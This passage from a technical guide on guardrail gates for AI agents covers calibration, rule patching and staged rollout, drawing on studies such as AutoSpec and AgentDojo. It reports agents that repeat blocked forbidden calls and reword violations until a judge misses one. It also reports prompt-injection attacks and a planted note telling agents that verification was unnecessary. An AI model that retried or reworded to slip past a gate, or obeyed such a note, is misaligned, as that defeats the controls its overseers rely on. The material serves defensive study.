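| New users or attackers | Unusual permitted work, or new kinds of violation | Collect known-good cases from the new users and plant violations of the new kind |

A patch to the gate's own rules also calls for recalibration.

The first check can be small if its purpose is to catch a serious failure. Suppose a gate caught 95% of violations before a change, and the tester runs 20 independent planted violations of the new kind. The tester decides beforehand to investigate if the gate catches 16 or fewer. If the gate still catches 95%, the chance of an investigation is 1.6%. If its detection rate has fallen to 54%, the chance is more than 99%. But if the rate has fallen to 85%, which triples the number of misses, the chance is about 35%.

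Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that the gate still works. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% still takes 59 violations without a miss, and a new threshold needs the same test. The 24 states that Chen and colleagues used were enough to turn a useless probe into a good one, but too few to show that its miss rate was low. A small sample can justify no longer relying on a gate as a control, but the full test is required before relying on it again.

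## Patching the rules and testing the patches

If a gate makes errors because one of its rules is wrong, someone has to patch the rule, since moving a threshold won't correct them. After a miss, the rule needs to block more, and after a false block it needs to block less. Either change can cause new errors in cases that the old rule handled correctly, so checking that the reported error is gone isn't enough.

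### One repair cycle on the payment cap

Suppose the payments assistant's gate applies the daily cap of 500 per recipient by keeping a running total for each bank account. Reviewers find two errors. The assistant sent 300 to each of a supplier's two accounts, so the supplier received 600 and the gate missed the violation. On another day, the bank rejected a transfer of 420, and the gate blocked the retry because it had already counted the rejected transfer.

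The reviewers check both cases against the policy to confirm that the gate was wrong, and an engineer then looks for the cause. The log shows which rule caused the false block. A miss leaves no such entry, so the engineer replays the case and finds that the total for the second account was zero because the rule treats each account as a separate recipient. If the gate has no information about who owns an account, it needs access to the supplier register before any new rule can work.

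The first patch keeps totals by the account holder's name and subtracts any money that comes back from the recipient. It fixes both errors, but when the engineer reruns all the old cases, two that used to be right are now wrong:

| Proposed transfer | Right verdict | Original rule | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, after 420 the same day | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 81, after 420 the same day | Block | Block | Block | Block |
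| 300 to a supplier's second account, after 300 to its first | Block | **Allow** | Block | Block |
| 420 again, after the bank rejected the first attempt | Allow | **Block** | Allow | Allow |
| 400, after the supplier received 500 and paid back 400 | Block | Block | **Allow** | Block |
| 300 to one J. Smith, after 300 to a different J. Smith | Allow | Allow | **Block** | Allow |

The policy limits what the assistant sends, so a repayment by the supplier doesn't make room for another transfer. The second patch identifies recipients by their number in the supplier register and subtracts only transfers that the bank reports as rejected.

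The patched gate gets all six cases right, but the engineer wrote the patch with those six in view. A rule that exempted every transfer of exactly 420 would also have fixed the fourth case. The last step is therefore to test the gate on a held-out set of labelled cases that nobody used for patching. The set might include a supplier with three accounts, or a rejection that the bank reports after midnight. If the engineer uses a failure on this set to write another patch, that case joins those used for patching, and the next version needs new held-out cases. The gate also needs recalibrating after a patch, as it would after any other adjustment.

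### How AutoSpec edits rules

Ma and colleagues built AutoSpec to automate most of this cycle. It starts with rules written by experts, recorded agent sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent. The rules flag a session if any of them fires on any event in it. AutoSpec then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current rules on all the labelled sessions, and stop if their score has reached a target.
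2. Collect the unsafe sessions that the rules missed and the safe ones that they flagged.
3. Find the smallest combination of predicates that is true of every missed session and of none of the wrongly flagged ones. This step uses inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from examples.
4. Use those predicates to generate candidate edits. An edit can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, remove a condition, or add an alternative rule.
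5. Score each candidate on all the labelled sessions and pick the best.
6. Adopt it if it scores higher than the current rules and start again. Otherwise, stop.

The score is F1. If the rules catch *c* unsafe sessions, miss *m* and wrongly flag *b* safe ones,

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *b*)

A perfect set of rules has an F1 of 1. If two candidates have the same F1, AutoSpec picks the one with higher precision, meaning a larger share of its flags are correct. If they are still tied, it picks the one with fewer unresolved errors, and then the one with fewer rules.

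Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with a rule that flags every network call. In the first round, AutoSpec finds that nine of the false alarms came from scripts that only used a package manager to fetch software, so it adds an exception for package managers. In the second, it finds that the rule missed a script that sent out a credential by a route the network-call predicate doesn't detect, so it adds a rule that flags scripts that both read a credential and contact an outside host.

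In that example the script reads the credential at one step and contacts the host at another, but the formal definition applies a rule to one event at a time. The new rule can work only if its predicates also cover earlier steps. The email assistant's gate would likewise need to connect opening a medical record with sending an email three steps later.

Fixing a miss often creates false alarms, so AutoSpec also tries bundles of edits that broaden the rules in one place and narrow them in another. Without bundles, its F1 on code-running agents fell from 0.98 to 0.72. Some errors remain because no predicate in the library describes what distinguishes them, and the engineer can use these errors to see where a new predicate is needed.

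### AutoSpec's results and its held-out tests

The researchers used 291 sessions, 191 from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots.

| | Unsafe sessions missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert rules | 1 | 31 | 0.698 |
| Code, AutoSpec | 0 | 2 | 0.980 |
| Robots, expert rules | 35 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Robots, AutoSpec | 3 | 4 | 0.933 |

The claim of up to 94% fewer false positives refers to the fall from 31 to 2. For the robots, false positives rose from none to four while misses fell by 32, which is probably a good trade. The search took four rounds for code and five for robots, and finished in about 20 seconds or less on a laptop.

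The counts don't fit Ma and colleagues' description of these as results on held-out sessions. The robot rows account for all 52 unsafe robot sessions in the data. AutoSpec's F1 scores are identical to its scores on the sessions used to refine the rules. For code, the expert rules' figures imply 38 unsafe sessions, while AutoSpec's precision of 0.960 with two false alarms implies that it caught 48, so the 31 and the 2 may come from different sets of sessions. It is safer to read the table as showing how well the rules fit cases that AutoSpec had already seen.

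Clearer evidence comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers refined the rules on a random 70% of the sessions and tested them on the other 30%. The rules caught 91.7% of the unsafe code sessions with no false alarms, and 88.9% of the unsafe robot sessions with a precision of 80%. F1 was only 1.6 points lower for code and 4.7 points lower for robots than on the sessions used for refinement, so the edits didn't only work on the examples they were based on.

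However, the test is too small to establish a low miss rate. The percentages are consistent with two misses in 24 unsafe code sessions and two in 18 robot sessions, which give 95% intervals for the miss rate of 1% to 27% for code and 1% to 35% for robots. A random split also puts similar risks on both sides, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of violation. The code test may also be easier than real use, because the researchers generated its safe sessions with prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates.

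### Which errors the score favours

F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose two candidate rules face the same 100 violations:

| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.947 | 100% |
| Candidate B | 99 | 1 | 10 | 0.947 | 91% |

Their F1 scores are equal, so AutoSpec would choose candidate A for its precision, even though A misses ten times as many violations. That choice might suit a monitor whose users ignore it when it raises too many alarms. For a gate that guards medical details, the engineer should first discard every candidate whose miss rate is over the limit, then pick the one with the fewest false blocks from the rest.

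An automatic repair can make rules much worse at catching unsafe sessions. In one of the paper's comparisons, Ma and colleagues replaced the logic-learning step with a simpler way of ranking predicates. The edited rules raised no false alarms on the code sessions but missed 26 of the 38 unsafe ones, while the expert rules had missed one. The researchers attribute the result to overfitting, meaning that the edits fitted the sessions they were based on too closely to work on others.

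AutoSpec runs the same risk because it tries hundreds of candidates and scores them on the sessions that produced the errors. By the calculation that Jawad and colleagues used for prompts, a candidate chosen from 600 fixed in advance must catch every violation in a test of at least 83 to give 90% confidence that it misses no more than 10% of violations. AutoSpec evaluated 600 candidates on the robot data, which contains 52 unsafe sessions, and it built the candidates from that same data.

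The source of the labels also matters. People labelled the sessions in these experiments by hand, but Ma and colleagues suggest that in everyday use the labels could come from users approving or rejecting an agent's actions. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A repair system that learned from such approvals would treat correct blocks as false alarms and add exceptions until the commands got through.

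### A repair that passed all the old tests

A secret scanner searches source code for access keys and passwords that programmers left there by mistake. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, describes tests of three scanners, mainly Mishra's own. That scanner has 43 rules, each with a text pattern for one kind of secret, and a fallback that flags random-looking strings. It passed all its existing tests, but those tests put the sample keys in much the same position each time.

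Mishra applied a form of mutation testing that varies the text around a key. For 24 of the rules, a program placed generated keys in up to 12 contexts, such as a quoted value, a configuration file or a web address, with 120 keys per context. In ten contexts, the right rule fired at least 99.76% of the time. When a key ended in a hyphen, the right rule fired only 52.33% of the time. The fallback flagged another 23.2% of these keys at a lower severity, and the scanner reported nothing for the remaining 24.5%.

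The 52.33% detection rate is an average over the five rules whose keys can end in a hyphen. Of the keys that do, two rules detected none and the other three detected 84% to 89%. Few keys end in a hyphen, so 52.33% isn't the scanner's overall detection rate. If the last character of a SendGrid key (used to send email) is random, one key in 64 ends in a hyphen, and the scanner misses it. One common type of login token can never end in a hyphen.

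The cause was that each pattern had to end at a "word boundary", a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no such point between a key's final hyphen and a closing quotation mark, so patterns of fixed length failed to match keys that ended in a hyphen. Patterns of flexible length could often still match the key without its final hyphen.

Mishra tried two patches:

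| | The character after the key must not be | Hyphen-ended keys detected | Letter-ended keys detected when a hyphen follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | A letter, digit, underscore or hyphen | 100% | 0% under the two fixed-length rules |
| Patch B | A letter, digit or underscore | 100% | 100% |

Both patches passed every test in the original set. On 292,527 lines of real code, the scanner reported the same 67 findings with either patch as before. Mishra then added the kind of case in the last column, where a key ends normally but the surrounding text continues with a hyphen, as in "KEY-suffix". The unpatched rules had handled it correctly, but Patch A broke two of them completely.

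According to the paper's abstract, the original tests caught this, but its detailed account shows that both patches had passed them. Mishra found the fault by asking where the repair might be stricter than the condition it replaced. An engineer can do this for any patch by comparing the old and new conditions, finding inputs they treat differently, and adding test cases of that kind. Patch A mentions hyphens and the old condition doesn't, so a key followed by a hyphen is an obvious case to try. For the payment cap, the obvious case would be a refund from a supplier.

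The first version of Mishra's tests hid the original fault because it placed each key next to the word SECRET. That word triggered a general rule every time, so detection appeared to be 100%. A test of a patch therefore has to record which rule fired as well as the verdict.

The other two scanners failed in different ways. Gitleaks handled final hyphens correctly, but its detection rate fell to a third when a key appeared as a function argument. TruffleHog was unaffected by context but recognised only six of the ten key types in the comparison. Cases collected from one tool's past failures may therefore be a poor test of another tool.

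### Nine years of exceptions

People often patch false alarms by adding exceptions, which can accumulate. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) tracked such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding signs of an attack in computer logs. These rules are monitors, but their maintainers handle false alarms much as gate maintainers do.

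The researchers wrote a program to compare successive versions of each rule. It counted a revision as adding an exclusion if the rule's exceptions grew but the conditions it looks for did not. Among 8,234 revisions, 1,642 added exclusions and 304 removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 broader.

An estimated 89.9% of exclusions were still in force one year after they were added, and 86.7% after three years. These are Kaplan-Meier estimates, which count each exclusion only for the time the researchers could observe it, so recent additions don't distort the results. About three quarters of the removals happened within the first year, and almost none happened after two years.

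Each exclusion can be a sensible response to a real problem. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were real attacks, and about half concerned activity with a legitimate business reason. The maintainer of a noisy rule usually has no authority to remove the harmless program that triggers it. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of work, and is impossible if nothing in the log distinguishes the harmless cases from the harmful ones. Lowering the severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule gives up everything it detects. An exclusion stops one known source of noise and keeps the rest of the rule.

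An exclusion can only remove cases from what a rule flags. So unless people also withdraw exclusions or broaden the rule in other ways, each exclusion they add will either raise the rule's miss rate on a given set of violations or leave it unchanged.

Testing exceptions one at a time may not reveal their combined effect. Suppose each new exception to the email assistant's rules lets through 0.5% of violations. A test set of 59 violations has a 74% chance of containing none that fall under a particular exception, so most such exceptions would pass. Twenty of them, each covering different violations, would add ten percentage points to the miss rate. If all 20 passed on the same 59 cases, rerunning those cases would still show no misses. A new random set of 59 violations would have a 99.8% chance of showing at least one miss.

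Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, without having tested it, that exclusions last because they stop the alerts that would prompt someone to review the rule. Gates have a similar imbalance, because users complain about false blocks but may never learn of a miss.

The researchers found no evidence that maintainers removed an exclusion from a rule sooner when no other rule covered the same attack technique. Of the 71 exclusions on rules without overlap, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with some overlap. The first group is too small to rule out a modest difference.

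One rule in the collection has gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 remain. Maintainers replaced the other three with respelled versions. According to a comment beside one of the broadest exclusions, each organisation should replace it with the specific applications that organisation uses. That exclusion has not changed in three and a half years, and every organisation that copies the collection gets it by default.

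Thirty-one percent of the additions only put another value in an existing list, so comparing the rules' structure would have missed them. To know how many exceptions a gate has, an operator must count the entries in its lists as well as its rules.

The exact counts are uncertain. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and 83% of the additions the program detected in it were real, not counting changes too unclear to judge. The study also doesn't show how many attacks the rules missed because of exclusions, and new rules may have made up for some of the narrowing.

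### Deciding which edits to accept

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of deciding whether to accept a change to a set of checks. The checks were yes-or-no questions for a model judge, and a piece of work passed only if every answer was "yes". A gate that blocks an action when any rule fires works the same way. The main experiment used security reports on 12 invented cloud systems. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew which reports should pass.

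Language models first revised the checks without any labelled examples, with instructions only to look for gaps and ambiguities. Four rounds of revision by Claude Opus to checks written by a person cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97.2% to 5.6%. Many of the added checks required advice on fixing the problems, which was not part of the task.

Another set of checks had already been improved with labelled reports and included a general question about whether the report left out any real weakness. Opus deleted that question from nearly every system's checks, calling it vague. The checks then caught only 25% of unexpected omissions in one run and 8.3% in another, down from 100%. Opus's edits had made this set too permissive, although its edits to the other set had made those checks far too strict.

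Tests written by the model didn't help. In an earlier attempt at repair, a model wrote 72 test reports and marked which should pass. The judge's verdicts matched the model's on 71 or 72 of them in every round, but the judge passed only 5.6% of the correct reports in the researchers' own set. The model had written its passing examples to the same mistaken standard as its checks. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised that pass rate to over 80%.

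The researchers then applied four acceptance tests to ten sequences of revisions:

| Acceptance test | What it accepts | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Revisions that barely change the results on labelled reports from four systems | Accepted a revision that cut correct reports passed on the other eight systems from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Protected checks | Edits that leave alone any check derived from people or labels, and new checks that fail no more than half of all reports | In one sequence, only 83.3% of correct reports still passed |
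| Credit for each check | Deletions that lose no catch, and additions or rewrites that fail no further correct reports | Allowed deletion of the question about omissions, so that only 25% to 50% of unexpected ones were caught |
| Protection and credit together | Edits that pass both tests | In one sequence, correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3% |

With the combined test, the other nine sequences stayed within five percentage points of where they started.

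The credit comes from the Shapley value, a method for dividing a result among its contributors. If three checks fail the same flawed report, each gets a third of the credit. If only one check fails it, that check has a unique catch, and deleting the check would let the report pass. Of the 186 checks the models deleted, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had wrongly failed a correct report.

An engineer can do the same for a gate by listing the violations that only one rule blocks. The engineer has to update the list after every deletion, because two rules that catch the same violation both look redundant until one is deleted. A rule with no violations on the list may still be essential if the test set contains no example of what it is meant to catch. The question about omissions lost its protection this way, because each system had only one report with an unexpected omission, and the researchers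 left that report out when deciding which edits to accept for it.

The combined test had an advantage over the regression test in this comparison. It could use labels from the systems on which the researchers scored it, apart from the report being scored, while the regression test used labels from four other systems. Two further datasets, with human labels, give a fairer comparison because every acceptance test used the same separate calibration cases:

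| Correct items that passed | Before revision | No acceptance test | Regression test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (answers based on source texts) | 71.4% | 48.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| SummEdits (summaries) | 78.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The regression test did as well as the combined one on RAGTruth but gave no protection on SummEdits, where its calibration cases showed little of the damage. The combined test recovered about half of the loss. All the judges and revisers were Claude models, so other models might drift differently.

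### Patches based on live traffic

Labelled cases become dated as users and attackers change, so some operators use live traffic to find errors. Pal and colleagues describe how they do this for Uber's gate, which screens users' requests and the agent's answers but not the tool calls in between. After deployment, the gate runs in shadow mode, logging its verdicts without enforcing them. When the log shows legitimate kinds of request missing from the gate's description, the system adds them to the list of permitted requests.

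Additions like these can conflict with the list of forbidden requests. For the payments assistant, "payments to approved suppliers" and "payments above the daily cap" both describe a transfer of 600 to an approved supplier. Pal and colleagues' system looks for overlaps between the two lists and determines which entry applies. On their benchmark, the gate had a false-approved rate of 4.7%, compared with 25.0% for a general-purpose model doing the same job. These figures compare two complete systems, so they don't show how much shadow mode or the handling of overlaps contributed.

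Shadow mode also lets a team test a patch with few labels. If the team runs the old and new rules on the same 10,000 actions, only the actions on which they disagree can change the error rates. Suppose they disagree on 40 actions, all of which the patch would newly allow, and reviewers find that 38 are permitted and 2 are violations. The patch would remove 38 false blocks and add 2 misses, which would raise the miss rate by one percentage point if there are 200 violations in total. Reviewers need to label only those 40 actions to count the changes in false blocks and misses, but the labels don't reveal violations that both versions allow.

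For a trained classifier, a patch usually means retraining, which can change how it classifies any input. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated retraining process at Sangfor, a security company. When its staff confirm a new kind of attack or harmful content, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training cases, half of them harmless.

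The harmless cases are meant to prevent new false blocks. If the new category is help with gambling, for instance, they include requests for material that discourages gambling, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the whole topic. The email assistant would similarly need examples of medical details going to an approved insurer, along with examples of the same details going to a supplier.

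Ming and colleagues report that the system deals with a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old process. Over two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. The researchers also report that the classifier kept its general screening ability over six rounds of retraining. An operator who retrains a gate should still compare its error rates on each earlier scenario separately, since a good average can hide a large decline in one of them.

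### An owner, a reason and an expiry date

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving exclusions an expiry or review date, so that keeping one becomes a deliberate decision. We recommend going further and recording an owner, a reason and an expiry date for every exception to a gate's rules. None of the studies above measured whether this reduces misses. For the email assistant, an entry might look like this:

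| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exception | Allow staff medical details to go to the insurer's temporary claims address |
| Owner | Benefits manager |
| Reason | The insurer is changing systems, and the gate blocked six valid claims in May |
| Expiry date | 31 August |
| Must allow | A claim form sent to the temporary address |
| Must block | The same form sent to any other address that is not on the approved list |

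The owner should be someone who will know when the reason for the exception no longer applies. Shortly before the expiry date, the operator can run the rules in shadow mode without the exception and log which actions they would block. If there are none, the exception can lapse. Otherwise, reviewers label the actions, and the owner renews the exception only for those labeled permitted, with narrower wording if necessary.

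A correction that will always be needed belongs in the rule itself. For example, the payment cap should always ignore transfers that the bank has rejected, so there is no reason to renew that change every few months. The operator should also regularly test the whole set of rules on new violations, even if every exception passed its own test.

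## From a validated gate to a working control

Error rates measured on recorded actions measure a gate's accuracy on what an agent proposed when nothing was blocking it. Once the gate starts to block actions, the agent may respond to a refusal by retrying, looking for another route or giving up, and its next proposal may be unlike anything in the recordings. This changes the mix of actions that reach the gate, which affects how much harm gets through and how much work gets done.

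### What agents do after a block

*MENTOR* (2026), which presents its own gate, also describes how agents behaved when several other gates blocked them. The agents often repeated the same call, or tried other forbidden ones, until they reached their call limit. One gate was a model judge that explained each refusal, but its record of the session left out the calls it had already blocked. Agents kept sending the same call and receiving the same explanation. In another case, a gate blocked all 50 calls, including harmless lookups, and gave the same reason each time.

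The message an agent receives when a gate blocks its call can affect how well it recovers. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, behind a gate that checks each call against formal rules. In one set of runs, a blocked agent learned only that its call had not gone ahead. In another, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. With this extra information, agents recovered from 48 blocked actions instead of 34, and four of the five models completed more tasks. The largest model completed fewer, 71.2% instead of 75.9%. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

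Retries also give a violation more chances to get through, as with the robot gate. Suppose a model judge misses 5% of violations, and an agent rewords a forbidden email until it has tried five versions. If the judge's errors on the five versions were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Errors on similar texts are probably related, so the real figure should be lower, but it could still be well above 5%. Rewording doesn't help against a rule in code such as the payment cap, which returns the same result every time.

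A limit on retries reduces this risk. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can revise a blocked call a set number of times. After that, the gate blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the gate's earlier feedback.

### Why ungated records are not enough

Ray proves that records of an agent running without a gate may not be enough to predict how much must be given up to reach a given level of safety. The proof uses two systems that behave identically until something blocks them. Suppose two versions of the email assistant, X and Y, each make two proposals per session, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. Without a gate, both versions' first proposal is a violation in 20% of sessions, and their second is always permitted. After a block, X's second proposal is still always permitted, but Y's is a violation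 half the time.

If the operator accepts no violations, the gate has to block every first proposal, since it can't distinguish the good ones from the bad. It can then allow X's second proposal but must block Y's.

| | Permitted first proposals blocked, per session | Permitted second proposals blocked, per session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Assistant Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

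The ungated logs and the judge's scores are the same for both assistants, so no analysis of them can determine which total applies. Finding out requires blocking the agent and watching what it does.

Another of Ray's invented examples shows how wrong a forecast from ungated records can be. An agent's first proposal gets a high score in 40% of sessions, and 80% of those proposals are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. Without a gate, 44% of sessions therefore end in a violation. Blocking the high scores would appear to cut that to 12%. But a blocked agent tries again, and its new proposal gets a low score and is a violation 60% of the time. That adds 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so 36% of sessions still end in a violation. A gate that kept a record of the first block and also stopped the second attempt would get back to 12%, but would wrongly block three times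 as many permitted actions as the original gate.

Ray also ran real gates with a small language model as the agent, on 949 AgentDojo episodes per condition:

| | No gate | Gate with 3B judge | Gate with 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Calls blocked | none | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks by stopping most calls. The fall in attacks with the larger judge could be due to chance.

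In a separate comparison on 389 matched episodes, 29 attacks succeeded only without the 7B gate, but 22 succeeded only with it. For the 3B gate, the figures were 34 and 5. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what happens later. Some of them may be due to ordinary variation, because two runs of the same task can differ even without a gate. A second set of ungated runs would measure this variation.

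Recorded actions are enough to test a gate when a block ends the session. As *SafeMCP* (2026) points out, the recording up to the block is then exactly what would have happened with the gate in force. If the agent can continue after a block, the gate needs a live test. *OSGuard* (2026) tests its gate both ways, on single recorded actions and in full tasks with feedback and a fixed number of retries.

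A gate that does well on recordings can have a modest effect in live use. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that its gate misjudged 8.4% of short recorded sessions and 10.0% of long ones. When the gate blocked a web agent's violations live and made the agent retry, the share of tasks completed within policy rose from 10.20% to 16.33%, which would fit an increase from 5 to 8 tasks out of 49. Even with the gate, the agent failed or broke the policy in about five out of six tasks.

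### Four gates for airline bookings

Blocking can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools accept any well-formed request even if the policy forbids it. If the agent tries to cancel an ineligible booking, the tool cancels it without an error and the agent may report success. In 78% of the failed runs, the booking database ended up wrong although no tool had raised an error.

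The researchers wrote four gates, each a short piece of code that reads the database before a change:

| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible under the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers |
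| Read first | Changing a record that the agent hasn't looked up in this session |

When a gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If a gate's own code crashes, the action goes ahead. The researchers chose this to avoid extra false blocks, but for medical details or large payments an operator would probably want a crash to block the action.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and five runs of each of the 50 tasks, the gates raised the number of successful runs from 74 to 105 out of 250 (29.6% to 42.0%). The 95% interval for the gain is 4 to 21 percentage points. The benchmark's own evaluator judged success from the final state of the database, so the gates' own verdicts couldn't raise the score, unlike the gate's verdicts in the distillation study.

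Reddy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain as before, so the original result is unlikely to have been luck. The repeat is weak evidence about new tasks, because it used the same 50 tasks on which the researchers had tested the gates from the start. Results also became more consistent, with the estimated chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task rising from 8% to 26%.

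Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something at least once. Successes there rose from 18 to 43 out of 130 runs. On the other 24 tasks they rose from 56 to 62 out of 120, which could be chance.

The researchers also compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted a block as wrong if that solution includes the blocked change. They did this for five candidate gates, one of which they had left out of the final four:

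| Gate | Blocks | Right | Wrong | Change in success without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Read first | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. It made the most blocks, none of them wrong, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But success fell by only 2 points, far less than the 12-point gain, so the gate's exact share of that gain remains unclear. The evidence against the baggage gate is stronger, since 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a change that the reference solution makes. An operator who looked only at the overall improvement would have kept that gate.

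Even when a gate correctly blocks an action, the block helps only if the agent then finds a permitted way to proceed. On one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs. On another, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Runs with the gates succeeded 16 times out of 16, while each version without them succeeded at most 1 time in 16.

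Two negative controls tested whether the gates help where they shouldn't. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, many tools already refuse forbidden changes, although the NOMOS tests found violations there too. When gates were added on eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The difference could be chance, but the researchers trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, a gate that checked whether the requested function existed blocked nothing in 200 cases, and success hardly changed (52.5% without the gate, 51.0% with it). The airline result therefore applies to tools that carry out forbidden requests silently.

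The choice of tasks also matters. The gain was 30 points on eight airline tasks picked because this kind of failure was common in them. With a newer model, GPT-5.2, it was 10.4 points on all 50 tasks, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 and nobody has repeated the test. On three of those tasks, the gates blocked something and success fell. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the blocks from the effect of the reasons the agent received with them.

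### The same checker, optional or compulsory

Forcing every action through a gate is worthwhile only if the gate gives good verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this with agents that decide whether groups of solar plants may feed more power into a local electricity grid. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the grid more than 5% above nominal. The grid is simulated, and a hidden evaluator has access to the true voltages.

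An ordinary gate for this job predicts the voltage from the same plant data the agent uses. When an attacker subtly falsified that data, such a gate approved 95% of unsafe requests. Xia's checker also uses readings from a few electricity meters that the attacker can't alter. It adds the predicted rise in voltage to these readings and compares the total with the limit. It then carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and checks whether the voltage responds as predicted. Under the same attack, it approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of safe ones, though all the safe requests were within 1% of the limit, where mistakes are most likely. An attack designed to defeat this checker got 20% of unsafe requests through.

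Xia then gave two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the checker as a tool. In the optional condition, the grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the compulsory condition, it carried out an approval only if the checker had accepted the exact settings the agent approved. Both conditions used the same cases and meter readings, and their prompts differed by one sentence.

| | Optional | Compulsory |
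|---|---|---|
| Haiku: sessions in which it used the checker | 93% | 99.7% |
| Haiku: unsafe requests that ended in a violation | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet: sessions in which it used the checker | 100% | 100% |
| Sonnet: unsafe requests that ended in a violation | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |

The small increases in violations could easily be chance, but there is no sign that making the checker compulsory reduced violations. Of the 47 violations in the table, 46 followed an approval that the checker had accepted. The other occurred when the checker's own trial step took the voltage 0.01% over the limit. In the optional condition, the agents also made 23 approvals that the checker had not accepted, and none caused a violation.

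In 43 of the 47 cases, the grid's records listed a solar plant on the wrong electrical phase. The checker uses the same records to interpret its meter readings, so its supposedly separate evidence was wrong too. After the smaller trial step, 44 of the 135 settings the checker accepted were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after the larger step. The checker used the smaller step when there was less room below the limit, so those requests were riskier to begin with. Even so, its decisions after the smaller step seem to be a place to improve it.

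The general relationship is simple. Let *u* be the share of violations that reach the gate and *m* the gate's miss rate. The share of violations that go ahead is

(1 − *u*) + *u* × *m*

Making the gate compulsory raises *u* to 1 but doesn't change *m*. If 93% of violations already reach a gate that misses 5% of them, making the gate compulsory cuts the share of violations that go ahead from about 12% to 5%. If the gate misses 90%, like agent A's gate in the earlier example, the share falls only from 91% to 90%. That gate needs better rules or a better judge before anyone makes it compulsory.

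Enforcement matters much more when an agent doesn't check. Xia also ran a script that never called the checker. The script caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory, but the compulsory check also stopped all of its safe work. In a separate experiment, agents had to do their own checks with meter readings, and a planted note said that verification was unnecessary. Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full and Sonnet approved one. Applying the gate to the agents' decisions across that experiment removed seven violations and added none. An operator therefore has good reason to enforce a sound gate even if the agent usually consults it, since a single misleading message may change that.

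The study has one author and covers one simulated grid and one family of models. Less careful agents might skip the checker more often, and requiring them to use it would then make a bigger difference.

### Introducing the gate in stages

An operator can limit the damage from surprises by giving the gate more power gradually:

| Stage | What the gate does | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
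| Shadow mode | Logs its verdicts and nothing else | Error rates on the agent's current proposals |
| Advice | Gives the agent its verdict and reason, but lets the action go ahead | Whether the agent drops, changes or repeats the action |
| Blocking | Stops the action | Whether violations fall, and how much permitted work is lost |

None of these studies tested the whole sequence, so the order of the stages and the time to spend on each are engineering judgements. Some rules may not need all three stages. The payment cap is exact and easy to test, so it could start blocking early, while the judge that looks for personal data stays in shadow mode.

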